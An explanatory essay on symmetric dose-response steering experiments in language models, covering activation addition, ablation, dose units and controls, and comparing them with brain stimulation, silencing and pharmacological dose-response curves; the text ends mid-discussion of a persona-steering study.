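# What symmetric dose-response tests can show about how language models encode values

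## What is being turned up and down, and what counts as a value?

A language model stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. An experimenter can change these numbers while the model runs and observe how its answers change. In a symmetric dose-response test, the experimenter chooses a direction in the space of activations that may represent something the model values or prefers. The experimenter pushes the activations along that direction by a series of fixed amounts, pushes them the opposite way by the same amounts, and plots the model's behaviour against the size of the push. The terms "dose" and "response" come from pharmacology, where researchers plot the same kind of curve for a drug.

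In one such test, the model reads a prompt that offers two tasks, such as solving a geometry problem and writing a short story, and completes whichever one it picks. While it reads, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracts it over the other's, at doses ranging from negative through zero to positive. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran this test on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model picked the steered task about 1 time in 100 at the lowest dose and about 99 times in 100 at the highest. Whether this shows that the vector controls what the model values depends on how they built the vector, how they measured the dose, and what counts as a value.

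### The residual stream and the vectors added to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token. The vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL (2019) and 5,376 in Gemma-3-27B. Because the layers work by adding to the vector, an experimenter can add another vector to it, and the later layers receive only the sum.

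The simplest way to find a direction worth adding is to compare averages. The experimenter collects pairs of texts that differ in the property of interest, often the same multiple-choice question followed by one answer letter or the other. The vector is the mean difference between the two sets of activations at a chosen layer:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the text that shows the property, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the text paired with it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) introduced this averaging under the name contrastive activation addition.

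A vector can also come from a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the activations. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, then used those choices to fit a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks Gemma tends to choose. They then fitted a linear probe, û = w·h + b, to predict the utility from h, the residual stream activation at the token that closes the user's message. On held-out tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87. They added and subtracted the weight vector w in the choice test.

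The two recipes can give different directions. A mean difference points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. A regression is fitted to predict which group an example belongs to, so it gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a great deal for unrelated reasons. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding the mean difference brings the negative examples closer to their positive partners, by average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. They note that a classifier's vector may have roughly the right direction but the wrong length. They also tested the first principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most, which can be almost perpendicular to the direction of the behaviour. In their tests on a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model, with questions about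 corrigibility (willingness to accept correction by people), the mean difference gave the target answer an average probability of 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier's vector and 64% for the principal component.

The proof concerns distances between activations and does not establish how the shift affects later layers, and the experiments cover only one small model. Still, they show that a probe's vector may produce a flat dose-response curve simply because it was built to read information from activations rather than to steer the model.

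### Adding, ablating and clamping

Write h for the residual-stream vector at one position and layer, and v̂ for the direction v scaled to length one. The number h·v̂ is the projection, the distance that h already reaches along the direction. Three operations change it:

- Activation addition: h′ = h + αv
- Directional ablation: h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂
- Clamping: h′ = h + (c − h·v̂)v̂

Addition, also called steering, shifts every activation by the same vector αv. Ablation removes the activation's component along v̂. Clamping sets the projection onto v̂ to a fixed level c, whatever it was before, so ablation is clamping with c = 0.

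Suppose the activations for two tasks have projections of 3 and 8. Adding 4 units gives 7 and 12, so the gap stays at 5. Clamping at 4 sets both to 4 and ablation sets both to 0, so either one removes the gap. Addition therefore biases a comparison that the model can still make, while clamping and ablation remove a difference it might have used to make that comparison.

Symmetric tests use addition because doses of +4 and −4 move an activation equally far in opposite directions. Clamping at +4 and −4 would move an activation that starts at 3 by 1 in one case and by 7 in the other. A negative dose also differs from mild ablation because it can push a projection past zero. Subtracting 4 from a projection of 3 gives −1, which may mean something other than absence.

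To compare fixed-strength addition with methods that bring every token to a set level, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tunes the strength of the addition until the average score along the direction matches the target. Individual tokens still end up with different scores.

### Doses in a common unit

The multiplier α means little by itself, because residual-stream vectors differ greatly in length between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives mean lengths, or norms, of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma and 35 for a Llama at the layers it steers. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore amounts to under 1% of the mean norm in the Qwen model and almost 30% in the Llama.

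Mistakes of this kind can produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris, using raw multipliers at a fixed relative depth. Steerability seemed to rise steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one, as an emergent ability would. But the same raw multiplier displaced between 12% and 27% of the activation, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when they corrected the unit, but also when they changed only the readout or chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, so the unit was one of several causes.

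The usual remedy is to state the dose as a fraction of the activation norm. Gilg and colleagues divide by the mean norm at the layer, and their doses run from −0.06 to +0.06. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm instead (h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂), so tokens with larger activations get proportionally larger changes.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related directions in a model that handles images and text, argues for measuring doses by the length of the mean difference instead of the activation norm. In the layers it steers, activations have norms of roughly 244 to 391, while the mean differences have norms of only 33 to 59. A dose of one full activation norm would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the model would produce gibberish. That is a good reason to keep doses small, but it is hardly a reason to avoid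 fractions of the activation norm. A dose of 1 on the study's scale is about 0.14 of the activation norm, and a reader who has both norms can convert between the two scales.

No unit guarantees that equal doses have equal effects everywhere. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its steering coefficients with the activation norm, which in a two-billion-parameter model rises from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same grid of coefficients therefore produced steering about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24, and the output became incoherent.

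### Readouts and controls

The vertical axis needs as much thought as the horizontal one. The measured outcome, or readout, may be the share of trials in which the model picks a task, the probability it assigns to an answer, or a score that another language model gives to its free text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, takes the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to two opposed answers, z⁺ and z⁻, and converts them to a probability over just those two:

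p = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

Differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 look small, and log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), make them larger. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.01 and 0.99 have about −4.6 and +4.6. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.7 to the log-odds, more than the 0.4 added by going from 0.5 to 0.6. With Raj's readout, the log-odds equal z⁺ − z⁻, the difference between the two logits, so they are close to what the network computes. Wu and colleagues use a similar measure, the log-probability of a target word minus that of a control word.

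A linear probe can show a symmetric dose-response even when the model's computation plays no part in the result. If a probe w measures the outcome at the layer where the vector v is added at dose α, its reading is w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v). The reading changes linearly with α, and the shift reverses when α changes sign. Moving the probe to a later layer only partly solves this, because the residual stream carries much of the added vector forward unchanged.

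A large enough push in any direction will change even a sound readout. The standard check is to add a random vector of the same length at the same place. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with any given direction, so it is nearly orthogonal to the direction being studied and tests for the effect of disturbance in general. Gilg and colleagues found that random vectors had no effect on the choice between tasks.

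Raj adds two stricter controls. The first uses label-shuffled vectors, computed by averaging the same examples in the same way but with the positive and negative members of each pair swapped at random. The second uses another set of random vectors, with their strength tuned to disturb next-word predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Across 109 settings in four models, the real vectors moved the average probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points in the intended direction, while the effects of all three kinds of control stayed near zero. Raj concludes only that the effect is specific to the learned direction, which may not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

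### A method that lost the word "value"

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues named activation addition in a 2023 paper, *Activation Addition*. They ran GPT-2-XL on a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and added it to the model's activations while it continued some other text. With the love-hate vector, the model continued "I hate you because" by calling the person beautiful. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

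Researchers had steered language models through their activations before Turner and colleagues did. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for suitable vectors by gradient descent. Researchers working on image generators had long been able to add a smile to a face by shifting one internal variable. Turner and colleagues contributed a method that needs only two prompts and no training. They had already used it on a small network that moved through a grid world, where it changed the goal the agent pursued.

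The steering method in *gpt2 steering paper announcement* was first called "algebraic value editing". That name makes some sense for an agent whose goal changes, but less for a language model that starts talking about weddings. It was dropped because an early reader objected that nobody knows what a model's values are. Turner describes it in the announcement as "more assumption-laden" than its replacement. The operation is the same today, so studies that again describe its target as a value or a preference need to give evidence that it is one.

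### Principle, preference and prospect

Researchers use "value" to mean at least three things. One is a principle that shows in a model's answers, such as honesty or benevolence. The experimenter contrasts answers that express the principle with answers that go against it, and measures how often the model gives answers that express it. Im and Li's corrigibility questions work this way. Such a principle should hold across subjects and regardless of the model's preference for the task.

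A value can also be an evaluation of an option, meaning how much the model favours it. Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as one of how favourable an object is to the model in its current context. They contrast this with a description, such as ice cream being cold rather than good. Such an evaluation has no fixed moral content, whereas a direction for benevolence should keep ranking harmless requests above harmful ones whatever character the model plays. When they prompted Gemma to play an evil character and had it begin answering harmful and harmless requests, the probe ranked the harmful ones slightly higher, though it had ranked the harmless ones well ahead under the default assistant.

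The remaining meaning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. There, the value of a state is the reward the system can expect from that point on. The counterpart in a language model is an estimate, partway through a proof or a program, of whether the current attempt will succeed. Because this is a forecast, it may be high for work the model would never choose or low for a problem it always picks. Natural measures of it are whether the model carries on or starts again, and how confident the model sounds.

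The choice test alone does not separate these possibilities. If adding a vector over the words "geometry problem" makes the model pick geometry over the short story, the vector may represent liking, expected success, or some principle that geometry satisfies better. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs cases where these differ, such as a hard problem that the model ordinarily chooses and an easy one that it avoids.

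### What it would mean to encode one

"Encodes" is just as ambiguous. On the weakest reading, which is easy to satisfy, a model encodes a value if someone can read it out of the activations. Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about and had no part in Gemma's choices. That probe still recovered a fair amount of Gemma's preferences, though less than the probe on Gemma itself. Wu and colleagues found that, in one representative model, the apparent selectivity of single neurons for a concept shrank to about a third when they measured it on new examples.

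A stronger reading requires that behaviour change when someone alters the representation. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model than Gemma, the probe of Gilg and colleagues predicted preferences even better than on Gemma, with a correlation of about 0.95, but steering with it moved the choice rate by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The Qwen trial used just ten pairs of tasks and one family of methods, so another way of steering might still work on that model. Wu and colleagues saw a similar gap on a smaller scale. Clamping the neuron most selective for a concept degraded the text without introducing the concept, whereas adding a direction spread over many neurons did introduce it.

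The strongest reading is that the model ordinarily uses the representation to make its choices. Adding the vector cannot settle this, because the addition may affect the choice by a route that the model seldom uses without intervention. Removing the direction is a more direct test. When Gilg and colleagues ablated the preference direction from every token in Gemma, the model made the same choice as before on 98 to 99% of pairs, even at the layer where adding the vector had its greatest effect. Neuroscientists describe this pattern as sufficiency without necessity, since adding the direction could swing the choice almost completely but the model hardly needed it to choose as it normally did.

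## What do neuroscience and pharmacology infer from such tests?

Neuroscientists stimulated and silenced parts of brains, and pharmacologists plotted responses against doses, long before anyone steered a language model. Both fields have learned, often from their own mistakes, how strongly such experiments support conclusions about mechanism.

A gain-of-function experiment increases the activity of part of a system, for instance by passing a current through brain tissue. If a behaviour then appears, the activity is sufficient to produce it under the conditions of the experiment. A loss-of-function experiment removes or silences the part. If the behaviour then disappears, the part is necessary for it under those conditions. Adding a vector to the residual stream is a gain-of-function experiment, and directional ablation is a loss-of-function experiment.

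Showing that something is necessary for an effect does not show that it is sufficient, or the reverse. A car needs fuel to run, but adding more does not start it. Conversely, activity in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, can be enough to make an animal retrieve a memory, although a number of studies had argued that retrieval does not need it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* uses this example to argue that a silencing experiment shows only that an area is dispensable in the conditions tested.

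A part that passes both tests may not be the only one that matters. For example, early lesion studies tied appetite to the hypothalamus, and researchers later found two groups of cells there that drive hunger and fullness. But *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* (Swanson, Chin and colleagues, 2022) lists several areas outside the hypothalamus that are also sufficient and necessary for normal appetite. The hypothalamic cells also influence movement and foraging.

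### Altering a behaviour without controlling it

Altering a circuit that controls aggression will alter aggression, but a circuit doesn't necessarily control aggression just because altering it changed how much an animal fights. Inferring that it does is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021) consider this mistake almost unavoidable when researchers infer a hidden cause from a single behavioural test.

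In an example from their own work, one of them used a drug to activate a particular type of hippocampal cell in mice, and the mice attacked intruders less often than control mice did. This was presumably because seizures interrupted the fighting, though the obvious conclusion was that these cells inhibit aggression. A stain for recently active neurons showed dense activity throughout the hippocampus, as after a seizure, and the videos showed mild seizures in some of the mice.

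Lewis and colleagues also note that researchers explain the same behaviour differently depending on which brain region they altered. When an animal freezes less at a sound it has learned to associate with a shock, researchers who altered the hippocampus tend to write about memory, while those who altered the amygdala tend to write about fear. Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to report what the animal did separately from what it might mean, to watch the animals, and to test several behaviours before claiming that a circuit is specific to one.

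The same caution applies to steering. A model that stops picking a task under a negative dose may value the task less, or it may have become worse at reading the task description. Comparing the result with a matched random direction helps rule out general disruption, but it would not reveal a side effect specific to the chosen direction, such as a new preference for whichever task needs the shorter answer.

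### Shifting a choice curve and flattening it

The closest parallel to steering a model's preferences comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just behind the eyes. When a monkey chooses between two juices, some neurons there fire in proportion to the value of one offer. Others signal which juice the monkey picks or the value of that juice. These recordings show only correlation, as a probe's predictions do. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested whether changing the activity would change the choice.

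In one of their experiments, monkeys saw two offers in sequence, some amount of a preferred juice A and some amount of a less preferred juice B. On about half of the trials, the experimenters passed a current through the area during one of the offers. They fitted a probit model separately to the trials with and without current:

P(choose B) = Φ(X)

X = a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A) + a₂(δ_AB − δ_BA)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number X into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. The amounts of the two juices are q_A and q_B. The term δ_AB is 1 when A came first and 0 otherwise, and δ_BA is the reverse.

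The fitted coefficients give three measures of the monkey's choices. The relative value, ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁), is the number of units of B that the monkey treats as equal to one unit of A. The steepness, η = a₁, is higher when the monkey chooses more consistently. The order bias, ε = a₂, is positive when the monkey favours the second offer and negative when it favours the first.

A change in ρ shifts the whole curve sideways, while a change in η tilts it around its midpoint. Suppose a monkey starts with ρ = 2, η = 2 and no order bias. The model then gives these probabilities of choosing B over one unit of A:

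| Amount of B on offer | At the start | After a shift (ρ = 3) | After flattening (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 8% | 1% | 24% |
| 2 units | 50% | 21% | 50% |
| 4 units | 92% | 72% | 76% |

An experimenter who tested only the offer of four units of B could hardly tell a shift from flattening, because the probability of choosing B would fall to 72% in one case and 76% in the other. Offering one unit distinguishes them, because B is then chosen less often after a shift and more often after flattening. A shift suggests that one juice has gained value relative to the other, while flattening suggests that the choice has become noisier.

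The distinction helps in interpreting the choice test on Gemma from the previous section. A vector that only muddled the comparison between two tasks would push the model towards picking each task half the time. The vector that Gilg and colleagues used shifted the choice almost completely in both directions, so it must have done more than muddle the comparison.

### What different currents did

An electrode in the orbitofrontal cortex cannot stimulate only the neurons for juice A, because they are mixed in with those for juice B. A current makes both groups fire more. If it raised both values by the same amount, the monkey's preference would not change, and the neurons would seem irrelevant.

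Ballesta and colleagues got round this by exploiting range adaptation. These neurons adjust their sensitivity so that their firing rates span whatever range of values is on offer. If the offers of A cover a wide range of values and those of B a narrow one, one extra spike corresponds to more value in an A neuron than in a B neuron. Write Δr for the range of firing rates, δr for the increase that the current causes, and ΔV_A and ΔV_B for the two ranges of value. The current then adds these amounts of value:

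δV_A = (δr/Δr) ΔV_A  and  δV_B = (δr/Δr) ΔV_B

Let u_A and u_B be the values of one unit of each juice. Without current, the monkey is indifferent when u_A = ρ_off u_B. With current, it is indifferent when u_A + δV_A = ρ_on u_B + δV_B. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the predicted change in relative value:

ρ_on − ρ_off = (δr/Δr)(ΔV_A − ΔV_B)/u_B

Suppose the current adds a tenth of the firing range, and the values of A span 6 units of B while the values of B span 3. The relative value of A should rise by 0.3, so a monkey that used to accept 2 units of B in place of one unit of A would now require 2.3.

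To test the prediction, the experimenters showed both offers at once and applied 50 μA in 97 sessions. Choices moved towards the juice with the wider range, and the steepness did not change systematically. The correlation across sessions was modest, at about 0.34, but held in both monkeys. In 33 cases they ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias generally followed the ranges. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the chosen juice is worth more.

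This is stronger evidence than a change in behaviour alone, because the theory predicted the direction of each shift. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* describes a similar experiment on hearing, in which monkeys sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating one area of the auditory cortex pushed their judgements towards the category that matched the frequency the stimulated cells were tuned to, but stimulating a neighbouring area did not.

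Ballesta and colleagues also applied stronger currents, of at least 100 μA and usually 125, while presenting the offers in sequence. When they applied the current during one offer, the monkeys favoured the other. Current during the second offer also made choices noisier. At these strengths, the bias towards the juice with the wider range disappeared.

Neuroscientists suggest that saturation within single neurons is one reason for the bias against the offer on the screen. The electrical current adds few spikes to a neuron that is already firing fast for the juice on display and many to a quiet neuron for the absent juice, so it raises the value of the absent juice more. Strong currents may also replace a neuron's natural firing with patterns the brain does not produce by itself.

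A follow-up study, by Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, went down to between 5 and 15 μA. During the second offer, these very weak currents flattened the choice curve without shifting it. During the first offer they did not affect the steepness. Together, the two studies give the following picture:

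| Current | Bias towards the juice with the wider range | Bias against the offer on the screen | Noisier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 μA | No | Little or none | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 μA | Weak | No | No |
| 50 μA | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 μA or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

Choices can become noisier because the values are noisy, because the comparison between them is noisy, or because the animal has trouble making the movement. If the weak current had made the values noisy, applying it during the first offer should also have flattened the curve, but it did not. Trouble with movement seems unlikely, because the monkeys did not respond more slowly or make more errors, and this part of the brain carries no known signals for movement. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison, which the monkey can make only once it has seen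 the second offer.

It is less clear why noise appeared at the lowest and highest currents but not in the middle. The researchers speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite small inhibitory cells, upsetting a balance that the comparison relies on, while the strongest may disturb nerve fibres passing through the area. Increasing the dose changed which effects appeared, not just their size, so testing only 10 μA and 125 μA would have missed the rise in the value of the offers, and testing only 50 μA would have missed the effect on comparison.

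### When silencing an area changes nothing

To show that an animal needs the orbitofrontal cortex to make choices, researchers have to disable it, not just stimulate it. Many now use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to silence an area for a few seconds. This leaves less time for the recovery that often follows permanent damage.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence the corresponding area in seven mice that were choosing between water and sugar water. In every mouse, choices became noisier, and the relative value of the two drinks varied erratically from session to session. Many of the mice fell back on habits such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice. The light had no such effect on three mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for the silencing.

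Experiments on rats had given different results. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex while rats chose between flavoured food pellets, and their choices stayed the same. The silencing did have an effect, because it stopped the rats from adjusting their response to a cue after its reward had lost its value. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the inner part in six rats. The point at which the rats were indifferent between two foods stayed at about 1.65 pellets to one, with a confidence interval of 1.56 to 1.74, and the steepness of the choice curve did not change either. As a check, they silenced the same area while some of the rats pressed a lever for food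 that took more and more presses to earn, and the rats gave up sooner.

Kuwabara and colleagues attribute the first of these null results to incomplete silencing. The virus that carries the light-sensitive protein infects cells less reliably in rats than in mice, and the protein used in the rats often inhibits neurons less effectively than the method used in the mice. On this view, the devaluation task, which was the positive control, worked because it came after the choice task, when the virus had had longer to take effect. That explanation fits the second study less well, because its choice tests began seven to eight weeks after the injections and continued for about eight more weeks without any effect emerging. Recordings from slices of the rats' brains confirmed that light made the neurons fire less, though the silencing may still have been incomplete.

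Gardner and colleagues argue instead that several circuits can support a familiar choice in parallel, so losing one makes no difference. They later looked for conditions in which rats do need the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, found that silencing the area disrupted rats' choices after the researchers had changed how much a food was worth to the rats. *Hot Off the Press* (2020), a bulletin of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, summarises the group's further finding that rats need the area to combine or update what they know about the options, but not to use knowledge that is already settled.

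A later experiment rules out a simple difference between species as the explanation. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), Gore, Hernandez and colleagues silenced part of the area in 12 rats with a different light-sensitive protein. The choice curves flattened, and the rats' preferences between two flavours no longer correlated with their usual ones. When they had no choice to make, the rats still responded faster to cues for larger rewards, so they could evidently see the cues and remember what they meant. They had also mastered the task beforehand, which counts against the view that animals need the area only for new or changing choices. The strength of the silencing and the details of the task remain possible explanations.

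Incomplete silencing is less of a concern in a language model, because ablation removes a direction completely. Incomplete silencing therefore cannot explain why Gemma's choices persisted after its preference direction was removed. Parallel routes still could, because the model may carry the same information along other directions.

These experiments also don't settle what the neurons represent. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, contrasts the theory that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the values of options with the theory that it represents the state of a task, such as which rule currently applies. Animals with damage there can still learn that a new object brings a reward, which is a problem for the value theory, while monkeys with extensive damage can still keep track of an unmarked change of strategy, which is a problem for the task-state theory. Defenders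 of the task-state theory can accept the stimulation results because they treat value as one component of a task state. Likewise, a steering vector that shifts a model's choices may change a broader representation of the situation that includes the model's preference as one part.

### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists usually summarise a dose-response curve with the Hill equation, which the physiologist Archibald Hill devised in 1910 to describe how haemoglobin binds oxygen:

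E = E_max Dⁿ / (EC₅₀ⁿ + Dⁿ)

Here E is the effect of a dose D, E_max is the largest possible effect, and EC₅₀ is the dose that produces half of it. The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply the curve rises. The equation assumes that the effect is zero when the dose is zero. The four-parameter logistic equation drops that assumption and lets the curve run between any two levels:

E = Bottom + (Top − Bottom) / (1 + (EC₅₀/D)ⁿ)

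If the response runs from 10% to 90%, with an EC₅₀ of 2 and n = 1, doses of 0.2, 2 and 20 give responses of about 17%, 50% and 83%. With n = 2, the same doses give about 11%, 50% and 89%. The dose must increase 81-fold to move the response from a tenth to nine tenths of the way up the curve when n = 1, but only ninefold when n = 2.

The choice curves of the previous experiments have the same form. Kuwabara and colleagues fitted their mice's choices with a logistic function in place of the probit. If R is the ratio q_B/q_A, their model can be rearranged as follows:

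P(choose B) = R^η / (ρ^η + R^η)

A choice curve has the form of the Hill equation, with the ratio of amounts as the dose, the relative value as the EC₅₀ and the steepness as the Hill coefficient. If the curve shifts, the EC₅₀ has changed, and if it flattens, the Hill coefficient has fallen.

A drug is more potent if its EC₅₀ is lower, because a smaller dose is enough to produce half its maximum effect. Its efficacy is the largest effect that any dose produces. Suppose drug X has an EC₅₀ of 1 and a maximum of 40, drug Y has an EC₅₀ of 10 and a maximum of 90, and n = 1 for both. At a dose of 1, the effect is 20 for X and about 8 for Y. At a dose of 100, it is about 40 for X and about 82 for Y. Either drug can therefore appear stronger in a comparison at a single dose, depending on which dose is used.

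An experimenter comparing steering vectors can also confuse low potency with low efficacy. The vector that barely moved Qwen-3.5-122B's choices may have low efficacy, or it may have low potency and need larger doses. The experimenter can tell these apart only if the curve clearly levels off before the model's output breaks down.

The equations need adapting for symmetric tests. A drug's concentration cannot be negative, and pharmacologists usually plot it on a logarithmic scale. Steering doses include zero and negative values, which have no logarithm. An experimenter can fit a logistic curve using the dose itself instead of its logarithm, or fit the positive and negative doses separately.

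### Why subtracting a vector is not removing it

Many drugs work by binding to receptors, proteins that trigger a response in the cell. An agonist activates the receptor. An antagonist binds without activating it, which blocks agonists but has no effect by itself. Some receptors are partly active even when nothing is bound to them, and an inverse agonist lowers this baseline activity.

Suppose a receptor has 20% of its maximum activity when no drug is present. A strong agonist might raise this to 100%, an antagonist would leave it at 20%, and an inverse agonist might lower it to 5%. If the baseline were zero, the inverse agonist could not lower it and would look the same as the antagonist. Several common antihistamines are inverse agonists at a histamine receptor, although pharmacologists long classed them as antagonists.

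An inverse agonist can reduce a receptor's activity only to zero, so its effect can never exceed the baseline activity. A negative steering dose has no such limit, because subtraction can push a prompt's projection along the value direction below zero. If the projection is already 0, subtracting 4 units takes it to −4, while ablation leaves it unchanged.

Ablation is therefore the closer counterpart of a fully effective inverse agonist, because it acts only where there is something to remove. Clamping the projection at its usual level is more like giving an antagonist, because it preserves the baseline and blocks any departure from it. Subtraction differs from both. If it makes the model avoid a task on the prompt that started at 0, the dose may have created an aversion, or merely an activation that later layers process badly. It has not removed a preference, because the model was not expressing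 one along that direction.

Even ablation assumes that zero is the right level for "absent". If the average projection on ordinary text is 5, setting it to 0 moves it away from normal. Replacing the projection with its average would then remove the information it carries about a particular prompt while disturbing the model less.

### Spare receptors

In 1956 the pharmacologist Robert Stephenson argued that a dose-response curve can level off before the drug has run out of receptors, because a strong agonist can produce the maximal response while occupying only a small share of them. The rest are known as spare receptors, although they are ordinary receptors.

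James Black and Paul Leff put this into a simple model in 1983. In its basic form, the response is

E = E_m τD / (K + (1 + τ)D)

where E_m is the largest response the tissue can give, K is the dose at which the drug occupies half of the receptors, and τ measures how effectively occupied receptors drive the response. Half of the drug's maximal effect occurs at a dose of K/(1 + τ), which can be far below K.

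Two hypothetical tissues each have a largest possible response of 100. In the first, the response is proportional to the share of occupied receptors and K = 1, so the curve is 100D/(1 + D). In the second, the drug binds a hundred times more weakly (K = 100), but τ = 99, so the curve is 99D/(1 + D). No ordinary experiment could tell these curves apart. Yet at a dose of 1, the drug occupies half of the receptors in the first tissue and about 1% in the second. The first curve levels off because the receptors fill up, and the second because a later stage of the response reaches its limit.

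Pharmacologists separate the two cases by destroying some of the receptors and measuring the curve again. If they destroy half, the maximum in the first tissue falls from 100 to 50. In the second tissue, τ halves to 49.5, the maximum drops only from 99 to 98, and the EC₅₀ roughly doubles, from 1 to 2. Destroying 90% would still leave a maximum of about 91, with an EC₅₀ of about 9. This looks much like the effect of an antagonist that competes for the same receptors, which shifts the curve to the right without lowering its maximum. The maximum in the second tissue falls by half only when 99% of the receptors are destroyed.

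A partial loss of receptors can therefore leave the largest response almost intact even when the whole response depends on them. The same kind of reserve might have kept the rats' choices steady if the light silenced only some of the neurons. A corresponding experiment on a language model would block some of the routes through which a value direction affects later layers, then measure the whole dose-response curve again. If the curve moved towards higher doses but kept its height, the blocked routes would have been carrying part of the effect, although a test at a single large dose would have found no change.

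## What curve would a linear value direction produce?

Pharmacologists can spot an unusual dose-response curve because they know which curve simple binding would produce. An experimenter who steers a language model needs a similar baseline. The simplest candidate is a value direction that acts linearly, so that each extra unit of dose adds the same amount to the log-odds of one answer over another:

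log(p/(1−p)) = b + kα

Here b is the log-odds without steering, and k is the amount that each unit of the dose α adds. Solving for the probability gives a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + kα)))

With b = 0 and k = 1.5, the curve passes through these points:

| Dose | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| −1 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| +1 | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| +2 | 3.0 | 95.3% |

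The first unit of positive dose adds 31.8 percentage points and the second adds 13.5. The probability levels off even though each unit still changes the log-odds by the same amount. A linear code therefore predicts an S-shaped curve with flat ends. This is the four-parameter logistic curve with its bottom fixed at 0, its top fixed at 1, and dose in place of log dose. Flattening is informative only if it remains after the experimenter converts the probabilities to log-odds.

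A linear value direction should produce a straight line because the score for each possible next token is the dot product of the final residual-stream vector h with that token's vector. If w₊ and w₋ are the vectors for two opposed answers, the log-odds between them are (w₊ − w₋)·h. Adding αv to h adds α(w₊ − w₋)·v to the log-odds, so the slope is k = (w₊ − w₋)·v. This is exact only if v reaches the end of the network unchanged and nothing rescales h + αv. A vector added in a middle layer may not directly affect the scores of the answer tokens, in which case the line stays straight only if the later layers respond in proportion to α.

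In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from a more general assumption, that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, each of which a logistic classifier can read. Adding more of one direction then shifts the log-odds of that concept in proportion to the amount added, whatever the prompt. They interpret this shift as a change in the model's prior belief in the concept, and examples in the prompt as evidence for it. With N examples, the log-odds become b + kα + γN^(1−s), where γ and s set how fast the evidence builds up.

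To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopath, after showing it between 0 and 128 answers that matched the persona. Their formula predicted the average probabilities at doses left out of the fitting, with a correlation of about 0.98. The S-shape held for doses up to 3 in either direction for three of the personas and up to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, the probability drifted back to 50%. The high correlation is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because any two S-shaped curves with similar midpoints correlate strongly.

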